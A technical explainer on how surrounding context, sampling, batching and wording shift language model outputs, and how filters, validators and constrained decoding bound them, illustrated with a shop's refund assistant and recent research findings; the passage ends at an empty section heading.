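# How context changes language model outputs, and how guardrails keep them within bounds

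## What goes into a prompt, and what a stable answer would be

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Software around it then picks one piece, appends it and runs the model again. Chatbots, coding agents and customer-service assistants all work this way. Each step uses all the text so far, so the answer to a question also depends on the operator's instructions, documents from a search tool and earlier remarks in the conversation, whether or not they are relevant. Context sensitivity is the degree to which a change in that surrounding text changes the probabilities of the model's outputs. Companies that deploy models usually add guardrails, which are checks that stop or correct outputs outside set limits.

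### Tokens, context and probability

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands, so its options at each step are limited, but the number of possible answers is enormous. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from one run to the next, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different twenty-token continuations.

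Everything the model reads before it answers is its context. In an assistant, this includes a system message (the operator's standing instructions), the user's messages, the earlier turns of the conversation, and the results of any tools. It often also includes passages that the software retrieves from a document store, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Markers separate these parts, but the model receives them as one long sequence of tokens.

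Write q for the question, c for the rest of the context and a for an answer. The model then defines a conditional distribution, p(a | q, c): the probability of each possible answer, given that question in that context. Since an answer is itself a row of tokens a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, its probability is a product:

p(a | q, c) = p(a₁ | q, c) × p(a₂ | q, c, a₁) × p(a₃ | q, c, a₁, a₂) × …

Each generated token becomes part of the context for the next, so a small early difference can lead to a quite different answer. But many differences are harmless. For example, "Yes, of course" and "Certainly" have separate probabilities, but both express a decision to grant the request. For most practical purposes, the probability that matters is that of the decision, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that express it.

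### One refund question in three contexts

Suppose a shop with an online support assistant allows refunds of up to $100 within 30 days of delivery. A customer writes: "My kettle came 24 days ago and cost $80. Can I have my money back?" Under this policy, the answer is yes.

Suppose first that the model gets this question alone. It doesn't have the shop's policy, only patterns learned in training from the terms of many other shops, some with 14 days and some with 60. Its probability is spread over yes, no and advice to check the shop's terms, so if it gives the correct answer, yes, it does so by luck.

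Now suppose the software retrieves the policy page and places it before the question. The prompt then includes the 30 days and the $100, so the model should assign nearly all the probability to "yes."

In the third case, the same question arrives after twenty turns of chat. The customer has asked about a late parcel, tried a discount code, and argued over a toaster that the assistant declined to refund because it was well past its refund date. The policy page is now thousands of tokens back, unless the software has dropped it to save space. The facts about the kettle haven't changed, so the answer should still be yes, even though the most recent refund decision in the context is a no. But whether the chat history should affect the answer depends on what it contains. If the customer mentioned in the fourth turn that the kettle had really arrived six weeks ago, the answer should be no.

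### Wanted and unwanted sensitivity

If the shop replaces its policy page with one that allows only 14 days, the answer about the kettle should change from yes to no. This sensitivity is wanted, and is the reason for retrieving the page. If the software also retrieves a page about the loyalty scheme, the answer should stay the same. This second requirement is contextual invariance, which means that p(a | q, c) should equal p(a | q, c′) whenever c and c′ differ only in text that is irrelevant to the question.

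In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) ran a strict test of this property. They asked five small open models to fill in a pronoun for a person, such as a mechanic, whose gender the sentence left open. Then they added a sentence before it in which a pronoun referred to someone else, such as the mechanic's customer. The customer's gender is no evidence about the mechanic's, yet changing it shifted the pronoun probabilities in all five models. In 19 to 52 percent of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, the dependence could not be explained by an overall shift alone, such as a tendency to repeat the last pronoun.

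A model needs some sensitivity to context to be useful. One that ignored its context altogether would satisfy the equation perfectly, but it would give the kettle's owner the same answer under a 30-day policy, a 14-day policy and no policy. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes both too little sensitivity and too much. Models sometimes override the supplied text with what they learned in training, and they are easily distracted by irrelevant text.

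The first kind of failure is easy to overlook because it resembles reliability. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six of that year's leading models 50 programming exercises from a well-known practice site after damaging the instructions. When they deleted 90 percent of the text but kept the descriptive function name, the models still produced the standard solution in 85 percent of cases. When they instead swapped a pivotal word, such as "max" for "min", the exercise required a different solution, but only 54 percent of the programs departed from the standard one. The true figure is probably lower, because the test counted any program that failed the original checks as a departure, and some of those will simply have been bad programs. The models had very likely seen these exercises in training. A refund assistant that saw many 30-day policies in training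 could similarly overlook a 14-day limit in its prompt.

It is also not always clear from a piece of text whether it should affect the answer. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models moral dilemmas and varied details known to sway people, for instance by turning anonymous hostages into the decision-maker's family. Most of the shifts made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the moral rule. The 132 people in a companion survey shifted too, by 8 to 12 points on average. Sauter and Schirmer do not treat this as a defect to remove. They suggest that a legal assistant might need to hold to the rule, while a personal one might properly give weight to family ties. The shop faces the same choice, because a customer's account of a hard month is irrelevant under a strict refund policy but relevant under one that lets staff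 make exceptions. Whether the assistant's reaction is a fault remains undetermined until the shop decides which policy it has.

### Variation from sampling

Two runs of the same question can differ even when the context is the same. The most common reason is that the software usually draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Hydari and Iqbal illustrate this with a toy support agent whose next step is to look up the order with probability 0.637, escalate the case with 0.202, ask for clarification with 0.142 or deny the request with 0.019. More than a third of its runs therefore begin with something other than looking up the order.

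A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. The model first gives each token i a raw score, or logit, zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. The figures above are for T = 1. At T = 0.5 the leading option in the toy example rises to 0.869; at T = 2 it falls to 0.453, and the chance of an outright denial goes from about 2 percent to about 8. As T approaches zero the procedure becomes greedy decoding, which takes the highest-scoring token every time.

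Callers cannot set the temperature on some models, so chance always plays a part in those models' output. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns developers that Anthropic's model no longer supports temperature or related sampling settings. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a developer posted an error message from a GPT-5 model that accepted only the default temperature of 1.

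Finding out whether the loyalty-scheme page affects refunds therefore requires comparing distributions of answers, not a single pair. This means asking the kettle question many times without the page and many times with it. If the assistant approves 70 percent of the time in both conditions, its answers vary but the page has no measurable effect on the decision. If approval falls from 70 to 55 percent, the page may be the cause, though with only twenty runs in each condition the standard error of that gap is about 15 points. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) asked each benchmark question twenty times on its own and twenty times after passages of meaningless made-up words. They then drew two mock groups from the plain answers alone to estimate how large a gap chance would produce, and subtracted it. Some instability remained in all eight models after this correction.

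### Variation from other people's requests

Models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that should make their output identical each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one of Alibaba's open Qwen models 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

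The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on the traffic at that moment. The low-level routines, called kernels, divide up long sums differently for different batch sizes. Many engineers had instead blamed the graphics chips (GPUs) that run the models, because their parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this was mostly not the cause, since a GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication a thousand times returns identical bits each time.

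Text from other users' requests in the same batch does not enter the context, and batching makes only a tiny change to the logits. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that this change matters only when two tokens are almost tied, because it can then reverse their order. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, the choice of subnetworks can also depend on the other requests in the batch, as *DiFR* (2025) points out.

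In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how such differences spread by running 350 requests through a small Llama model, first one at a time and then under ordinary batching. Typically the first several hundred tokens matched. After the first mismatch, the two versions had almost nothing in common, because the mismatched token became part of the context for everything that followed. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reasoning models are affected most because they write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

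Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the kernels to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all thousand Feynman answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the new kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a popular serving program, and the *batch invariance* page for vLLM, a rival program, documents an optional setting. The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. Gond and colleagues saw SGLang's throughput fall by 56 percent when one request in eleven required exact repeatability. They suspect this is why operators mostly keep the feature for debugging and verification. New kernels can also bring the problem back. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, checked 83 kernels written by AI agents and found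 that 19 gave batch-dependent results.

Exact repeatability does not improve contextual invariance, however. A deterministic server always returns the same answer to the same prompt, but adding the loyalty-scheme page changes the prompt, and the server may then consistently return a different answer.

### What a guardrail does

A guardrail is a check or restriction, outside the main model's judgment, that limits the model's inputs or outputs. By this definition, a line in the system message such as "never refund more than $100" is context rather than a guardrail, and how well the model follows it can vary with the rest of the prompt.

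The three main kinds of guardrail are filters, output validators and constrained decoding. Filters label incoming or outgoing messages as acceptable or not, often using a second language model called a guard model. Output validators check a finished output against criteria such as a data format, a business rule or the source document. Constrained decoding blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break a required format. In the shop, a filter might stop a message meant to make the assistant ignore its instructions, a validator might reject a refund of $140, and constrained decoding might ensure that the decision field reads only "approve", "deny" or "escalate". Hydari and Iqbal advise checking the action and its details before the system carries it out, because the refund command moves the money regardless of what the accompanying text says.

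All three limit the outputs without making them identical. Suppose the assistant approves the kettle refund in 95 percent of runs and refers the rest to a human colleague when its context contains only the policy page, but after twenty turns of chat it approves 60 percent and refers 40 percent. A validator that checks dates and amounts will accept all of these outputs, since both decisions follow the policy. If it checks only the $100 limit, it will also accept a response that wrongly denies the customer any refund. Conversely, an assistant that grants everyone $500 is consistent but fails the check every time.

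How much consistency is worth pursuing depends on the use. Gond and colleagues see a need for it in evaluation, auditing and software testing, but regard variety as a benefit in creative work. A shop can let the wording of its replies vary, but two customers with the same kettle and the same dates can fairly expect the same decision. The guardrail's record won't show whether they got it, because approvals and referrals are both recorded as passes.

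## How added text changes a model's next-word probabilities

Added text can change an answer only through the calculation that produces the next token. Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. The model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer updates the vector at every position. The updated vectors are called hidden states. Liu and Chu explain in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) that the model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position. It multiplies that vector by a table of weights to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax, the temperature formula given earlier, then turns the logits into probabilities. If twenty turns of chat make the shop's assistant less likely to approve the kettle refund, they do it by changing the hidden state at the last position.

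Earlier text reaches the last position through attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every token in the context a score sᵢ and a weight αᵢ:

sᵢ = (query · keyᵢ) / √d

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

output = Σᵢ αᵢ × valueᵢ

The query is a vector computed at the current position. The key and value are vectors computed from token i, and d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. A high score means the token's key matches the query well. The head's output is a weighted average of the values, and the layer adds it to the hidden state.

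New text adds its own values to the weighted average and, because the attention weights always add up to 1, takes weight away from everything else. It also has an indirect effect, because the hidden states of all later tokens, including those of the question, now depend on it.

### Attention dilution

Suppose that one token on the policy page, the "30" in "30 days", scores 5 in some head, and that n other tokens all score 0. The weight on the "30" is then

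e⁵ / (e⁵ + n)

where e⁵ is about 148. With 100 other tokens the weight is 60 percent. With 1,000 it is 13 percent, and with 10,000 it is 1.5 percent. The "30" matches the query as well as it ever did, but it now makes up very little of the average.

The "30" would need a score of 9.6 to keep its 60 percent among 10,000 tokens. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the general rule that the lead must grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Trained models can widen the lead only so far. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if scores stay within fixed bounds, every token's weight must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. They also ran about 4,000 tokens of code through two of Google's open Gemma models. The gap between the highest and lowest score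 in a head averaged 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger. A lead of 5 over typical filler is therefore large for an average head, although the widest gap in any head was nearly 33.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in a small model they had trained to pick the right document out of its prompt. When the number of documents rose from 500 to 10,000, the right document's share of a key attention layer's output fell from 91 percent to 1 percent. The layer's total output shrank by only about a third, so later layers received a signal of similar strength that came almost entirely from wrong documents. The model's success rate fell from 95.8 percent to 0.2 percent.

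Dilution was only part of the problem. When the researchers let the later layers use only the 256 best-scoring documents, success at 10,000 documents rose sharply, but only to 18.8 percent. A conventional search model, which compares the query with each document separately, reached only 20.2 percent. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from the task itself, since a larger collection contains more documents that resemble the right one. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95.0 to 16.2 percent on the same test, but its attention weights are not public, so nobody outside Google can say how much of that drop is due to dilution.

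The arithmetic above also leaves out a good deal about real models:

- Irrelevant tokens don't all score the same. In a long context, some will score highly by coincidence and take more weight than the formula suggests.
- Much of the weight goes to tokens with no useful content. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite a 15-billion-parameter model that put 46.7 percent of its attention on the very first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. Adding a gate that lets a head output almost nothing cut this to 4.8 percent. In a 4,096-token agent transcript, *FocuSFT* (2026) found only 13.5 percent of attention on the content after ordinary fine-tuning, against 41.4 percent with a training method designed to counter dilution.
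- A model has many heads. One of Meta's Llama models with 8 billion parameters has 1,024, and a token with little weight in one may have a lot in another.
- Some models use other formulas. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) describes an alternative to softmax that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so that the relevant ones can keep a constant share at any length. In Moonshot's Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers replace softmax attention with a running summary of fixed size.

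### Why some answers flip and others don't

A change in the hidden state shifts the logits, but, as with the rounding differences described earlier, whether it changes the answer depends on how close the decision was. If only "approve" and "deny" are in play and the temperature is 1, the probability of approval depends on a single number, the gap m between their logits:

p(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

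A borderline request with a logit gap of 0.1 in favor of approval has a 52.5 percent chance of being approved. If irrelevant text lowers the gap by 0.3, the chance falls to 45.0 percent and "deny" becomes the likelier answer. The same shift lowers the chance for a clear request, with a gap of 3, from 95.3 to 93.7 percent. Under greedy decoding, the shift always changes the answer to the borderline request but never to the clear one. Under sampling, both requests become less likely to be approved, but the borderline request's chance falls by almost five times as many percentage points.

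In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked models a question and then asserted another answer up to 1,000 times in the same prompt. Some answers flipped almost at once, some only after many repetitions, and some never. The logit gap between the two answers settled at a level that depended on the question and the model. Hu and colleagues prove that it must settle in an idealised transformer with an unlimited context. The attention formula suggests why, since a head takes an average, and adding more copies of a sentence only brings that average closer to the sentence. They also estimated whether the gap would settle above or below zero, which correctly predicted whether the answer changed in roughly 80 to 86 percent of cases, averaged over six models.

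The margin thus explains which answers are fragile, but not why irrelevant text changes the logits. Researchers have proposed several causes.

### Copying from the context

The best-documented cause is contextual entrainment, in which a model gives tokens a higher probability if they have already appeared in the context. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports it in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. In one example, putting only the random word "Promotion" before a question about what colour mangoes are on the inside makes "Promotion" a more likely answer. Such tokens usually start with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, which can increase by a factor of 10 to 100 when they appear in the context.

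Even so, the correct answer usually remains the most likely. When Niu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for capital cities after a distracting statement about another capital, that capital's logit rose by 4.2 on average, and the correct city's rose by 1.2. The correct city's lead therefore shrank from 10.8 to 7.7, which is still a very large margin.

The researchers then searched for the attention heads responsible. For capital cities they found 36 out of 1,024. Switching these off returned the distractor's logit to about its level without the added text, and lowered the model's scores on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by at most 3 points. This is strong evidence that the heads cause the effect, because the researchers intervened in the model instead of only observing it. But each kind of fact involved a different set of heads, usually 3 to 10 percent of the total.

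Larger models can be less affected by a false statement in the prompt but more affected by a random word. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested a family of seven models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Adding a false statement before the question, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich," raised the logit of the false answer by 9.69 in the smallest model but only 2.30 in the largest. The effect of a random word instead grew with size, from 0.82 to 1.97. A second family showed the same pattern. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at rejecting claims that conflict with what they learned in training, but also better at copying, and a random word contains no claim to reject. All of these are older models that were not further trained to act as assistants, so the trend may not hold for current products.

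In the shop, entrainment means that the word "deny" in the toaster conversation makes "deny" more likely for the kettle. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the measure to whole sentences and separates the tendency to repeat a sentence from that sentence's effect on all other responses. Entrainment directly explains only the repetition. It doesn't explain why passages of made-up words, which contain none of the possible answers, also make a model's answers less stable.

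### Context as evidence about the task

Some added text changes a model's answer by showing what kind of answer is wanted. Niu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top continuations included "love" and "football". After they added a sentence saying that the primary language in Russia is Russian, the top continuations became "Spanish" and related words. Copying would have favoured "Russian", so the added sentence seems to have shown that the unfinished sentence was about languages in the literal sense.

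One way to formalise this is to treat the model as if it were estimating which task t it faces:

p(a | q, c) = Σₜ p(a | q, t) × p(t | q, c)

Here the context c affects the answer by making some tasks more probable than others. According to Hu and colleagues, earlier theoretical work supports this view for prompts with many independent examples. That work does not cover their own experiment, which repeats the same assertion without new evidence.

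On this account, the toaster refusal is an example of how this shop treats refund requests, so it could make the assistant stricter even if the refusal never used the word "deny". Becoming stricter would be reasonable if the shop's policy were unknown, but it is a mistake when the policy page is in the prompt. There is less direct evidence for this account than for entrainment. The Argentina prompt is only one example, although Niu and colleagues also found more generally that related statements could help the correct answer, while unrelated ones usually lowered its logit slightly. Blank space isn't evidence about anything, so the account can't easily explain why it would have an effect.

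### Position and length

In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models answered best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of the context and worst when it was in the middle, a pattern they named "lost in the middle". For some years, researchers mostly attributed long-context failures to the model's failure to find the relevant passage.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) showed that this can't be the whole explanation. They placed the facts for a problem first, then up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays, and then the question. To check that the model could still find the facts, they separately asked it to recite the problem. With the full 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2 percent lower than without the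 essays.

They then removed possible causes one at a time. Replacing the essays with blank spaces took away nearly all distracting content, but accuracy still fell. Next they blocked all attention to the filler, leaving only the distance between the facts and the question. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list dropped from 97 percent to 47 percent. Dilution can't be responsible for this drop, because the blocked tokens receive no attention weight. Du and colleagues link it to earlier findings that training leaves models with a bias towards some positions, which would make unusually long distances harder to handle.

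In another test they put the blank spaces first and kept the facts right next to the question. Accuracy still fell, by up to 20 percent for Llama and 17 percent for Mistral, another small open model. Du and colleagues conclude that length itself lowers accuracy. A more cautious reading is that at least two causes are involved. The blocked filler shows an effect of distance, since it can't dilute the model's attention. The blank spaces at the start still take up attention, even though they leave the distance unchanged.

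The effect varies a lot between models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors on the addition task at any length. With 30,000 blank spaces added, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics problems and Gemini 2.0 gained about 6. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Length also can't explain the effect of a very short addition, such as the single word "Promotion".

Shortening the prompt helps. Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the relevant facts from prompts of about 26,000 tokens, then solve the mathematics problems from that copy alone. Its score rose from 35.5 to 66.7 percent.

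### Shorter reasoning

Context can also affect a reasoning model's answer through its intermediate steps. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five such models hard mathematics and science problems alone, after a long extract from Shakespeare, as the second problem in a chat, and paired with another problem. The models nearly always wrote less when the problem was not alone, by up to 74 percent. One exception was Kimi K2 Thinking, which wrote slightly more on the mathematics problems when they came second in a chat.

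Most of the lost reasoning was checking. In one Qwen model, the Shakespeare extract shortened the reasoning before the first candidate answer by 12 percent and the reasoning after it by 36 percent. To test whether the context itself was responsible, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had the model write them again, varying the text in front of the problem. The model ended its reasoning in 21 percent of cases with no added text and in 46 percent with 16,000 tokens of added text. With the added text, the word "wait", which often introduces a second check, also appeared about half as often. The model gave the same reasoning higher confidence ratings when the irrelevant text was present.

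How much accuracy falls depends on the model and the problem. The 74 percent cut was in Gemini 3 Flash on science questions, and its accuracy fell by less than a point, so much of the missing text was probably unnecessary. On the same questions, the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3 to 57.6 percent with the Shakespeare extract added. In a separate test of two models, accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard problems.

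Models check their work less in long contexts, but an experiment by Rodionov and colleagues suggests that this only partly explains why their answers get worse. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on examples with irrelevant text until it reasoned at almost its normal length. With 32,000 tokens of earlier chat, it still scored only 89.8 percent, against 96.1 percent without the chat, so the added text must also have made the reasoning less effective. The cause of the shortened reasoning is unknown, since the study offers no mechanism inside the network. Shortened reasoning also can't explain how context affects models that answer immediately.

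In the shop, a reasoning model that normally counts the days since delivery and then checks the count might skip the check after a long chat. Skipping it would do no harm for the kettle, which was delivered 24 days ago, but it could matter for an order that arrived in two deliveries on different dates.

### Rewording without added text

Answers can also change when nothing is added and the question is only put differently, for instance as "Am I entitled to a refund?" instead of "Can I have my money back?" Liu and Chu approach this with a Taylor expansion, a standard way to approximate a complicated function near a known point by a straight line. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that the two wordings produce at some layer. Then

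log p(a | h₁) − log p(a | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

where g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the log-probability of the answer changes as each number in the hidden state changes. The size of the difference can't exceed the length of g times the distance between h₀ and h₁, as far as the approximation holds. If a model brought all wordings of a question to the same hidden state, the distance would be zero and so would the difference.

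Liu and Chu found the opposite in eleven models of up to 4 billion parameters. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but the product of the distance and the gradient still grew. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, pictures of the same class mostly moved closer together over the first three stages.

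They also tested the idea by overwriting the hidden state for one wording with the hidden state for the other and letting the remaining layers run as usual. In a Qwen model, the average difference in log-probability before overwriting was 2.49, which corresponds to a twelvefold difference in probability. Overwriting a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66, and overwriting three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, or about twofold. Part of the reduction is built into the method, because later overwriting leaves fewer layers in which the two wordings can diverge.

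The account also doesn't explain why training leaves the hidden states of equivalent wordings so far apart. A high upper bound allows a large change in the answer but doesn't require one, and a straight-line approximation is least reliable when the hidden states are far apart, which is the case of most interest. Researchers can still use the account to compare edits before looking at any answers. In most of Liu and Chu's tests, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces and capitals, then by replacing a few words with synonyms.

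## Wording, formatting and irrelevant text

Much of the early concern about harmless edits came from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). The study took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and changed only the punctuation after labels such as "Answer", the capitalization of the labels, the spacing between fields and the style of numbering. For Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, the gap between the best and worst formats reached 76 percentage points. Gaps that large were rare, and the median with ten random formats per task was 7.5 points. The format could also change which of two models scored higher. The ranking of LLaMA-2-13B and the much larger 70B version reversed by at least 2 points about 14 percent of the time. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts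 for the chat version of the 70B model.

### How much was scoring error

Sclar and colleagues mostly counted a model's answer as correct if the right option had the highest probability among the permitted ones. This can give the wrong result when a model is about to write "The correct option is B", because the letter B is then an unlikely next token, and its rank among the other unlikely letters may have little to do with the answer the model would have given.

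In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. They scored the results twice, once with the usual automatic methods and once by having another language model compare each written answer with the correct one. On a school science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model judge, the standard deviation was half a point. On a mathematics benchmark, where the usual scoring program already recognises equivalent expressions, both methods found little variation. Much of the early alarm about prompt wording therefore came from the scoring methods.

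Models used as judges are also sensitive to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models picked the better of two responses under two differently worded judging prompts. One model chose the same response under both prompts on eight of ten questions, and the other did so on seven. Ten questions is a tiny sample, though, and picking the better response is harder than checking an answer against a known solution. Hua and colleagues also had people grade 3,600 of the answers, and the majority human grades closely matched the judge's.

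In those human grades, 73 percent of the questions were either right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve. For the other questions, about one in four, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 52 percent were consistently right or wrong. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have little effect, which is true of average accuracy but not of every question. More answers must have changed than these figures show, since a question that a model gets wrong in twelve different ways still counts as agreement. The researchers used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

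A scoring error can also be a real failure when the model is part of a larger system. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports on 140,000 responses from four models, using five ways of requesting an output format. Much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether a program could read the answer. If the shop's software looks for the word "approve" in a fixed field and the model writes a friendly sentence instead, a judge would mark the answer correct, but the customer would get no money.

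Requesting a format can also make the answer worse. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that every open-weight model tested reasoned and wrote less well when the prompt demanded structured output, while recent closed models showed little or no decline. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) similarly concludes that newer models depend less on carefully chosen examples but still react to phrasing, requested format and the available tools.

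### Measuring changes that cancel out

A model's average can stay still while its answers to individual questions move, as long as the gains and losses are about equal. Zhang and colleagues defined two measures to detect this. Let sᵢ₀ be the probability that the model answers question i correctly with nothing added, and sᵢⱼ the probability when irrelevant context j comes first. With M contexts and N questions, the change for one question is

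Δᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀

and the three summary figures are

average change: Δ = (1/N) Σᵢ Δᵢ

instability: INS = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

worst-tail degradation: WTD = −(mean of Δᵢ over the worst K percent of questions)

Zhang and colleagues set K to 10, so WTD is the average loss in the worst tenth.

Suppose a test has ten questions. Irrelevant text raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.4 to 0.9 on two of them, lowers it from 0.9 to 0.4 on two others, and doesn't change it on the other six. The average change is (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5) / 10 = 0, so average accuracy would show no effect. INS is (4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.2. The worst tenth is a single question, which lost 0.5, so WTD is 0.5.

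Chance inflates both INS and WTD. Random errors in Δᵢ can't cancel once the minus signs are gone, and the ten percent of questions that look worst will include some that were unlucky. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtract the noise floor described earlier. For OpenAI's gpt-5.5 on one benchmark, noise made up about half of each measured value, 2.2 of the 4.6 percent for INS and 10.6 of the 20.6 percent for WTD.

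The correction probably lowers the numbers a little too much, so the corrected numbers below are more likely to be too low than too high. On GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-120b has an average change of −2.1 points but a corrected INS of only 1.2. This is impossible for the true values, because the average size of the changes can't be smaller than the size of the average change. Zhang and colleagues also tried another method for WTD, picking the worst questions using half of the runs and measuring the loss in the other half. It gave a higher figure than the correction in 31 of 32 cases.

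### Ten thousand tokens of nonsense

Zhang and colleagues used meaningless text as the irrelevant text in this study. They generated random strings of three to eight letters, such as "grfogdm" and "qzdk", removed any that resembled common English words, and joined the rest into ten passages of 10,000 tokens each. They put one passage in a separate message before the question, and ran each question twice with each passage, for a total of twenty runs per question with added text. The 1,690 questions came from four benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (multiple choice in many subjects), GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). They turned off the models' reasoning, or used the lowest setting where it could not be turned off.

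Average accuracy usually changed by less than 3 points. The GPQA-Diamond results, in percent, include the highest INS and the highest WTD in the study:

| Model | Accuracy with nothing added | Average change | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| gpt-5.4 | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| gpt-4.1 | 57.3 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
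| Grok 4.20 | 54.5 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4 | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Mistral Large 3 were unstable in different ways. Gemini had the highest INS, 13.6 percent, but much of it was improvement, and the nonsense raised its average by 8.5 points. Mistral had the highest WTD. On its worst 19 questions, the chance of a correct answer fell by 53 points on average, although its overall accuracy fell by only 3 points. DeepSeek's model was steadier than gpt-5.5 here but had a WTD of 27.4 percent on the factual questions. Across all four benchmarks, gpt-5.5 was the most consistent of the models without reasoning, with an INS of at most 4.9 percent and a WTD of at most 12.2 percent.

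A low INS doesn't always mean that a model is stable. On Humanity's Last Exam, gpt-4.1 had an INS of only 1.0 percent, but it initially answered just 3.8 percent of the questions correctly, so its accuracy could not fall much further.

Some of the changed answers differed only slightly in how the model reached them. When asked for 22 / 2 + 9 without any added text, gpt-5.4 began with the wrong option, 19, then worked through the sum and corrected itself to 20. After the nonsense text, it began with 19 again but didn't correct itself. In another case the nonsense helped. The model was asked which of a list of vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, but the list also contained consonants. Without the nonsense it chose Z, which has no such axis but isn't a vowel. With the nonsense it correctly chose E. Most of the new errors on MMLU-Pro were calculation mistakes, while nearly all of those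 on the factual questions were false factual claims.

### Which questions change

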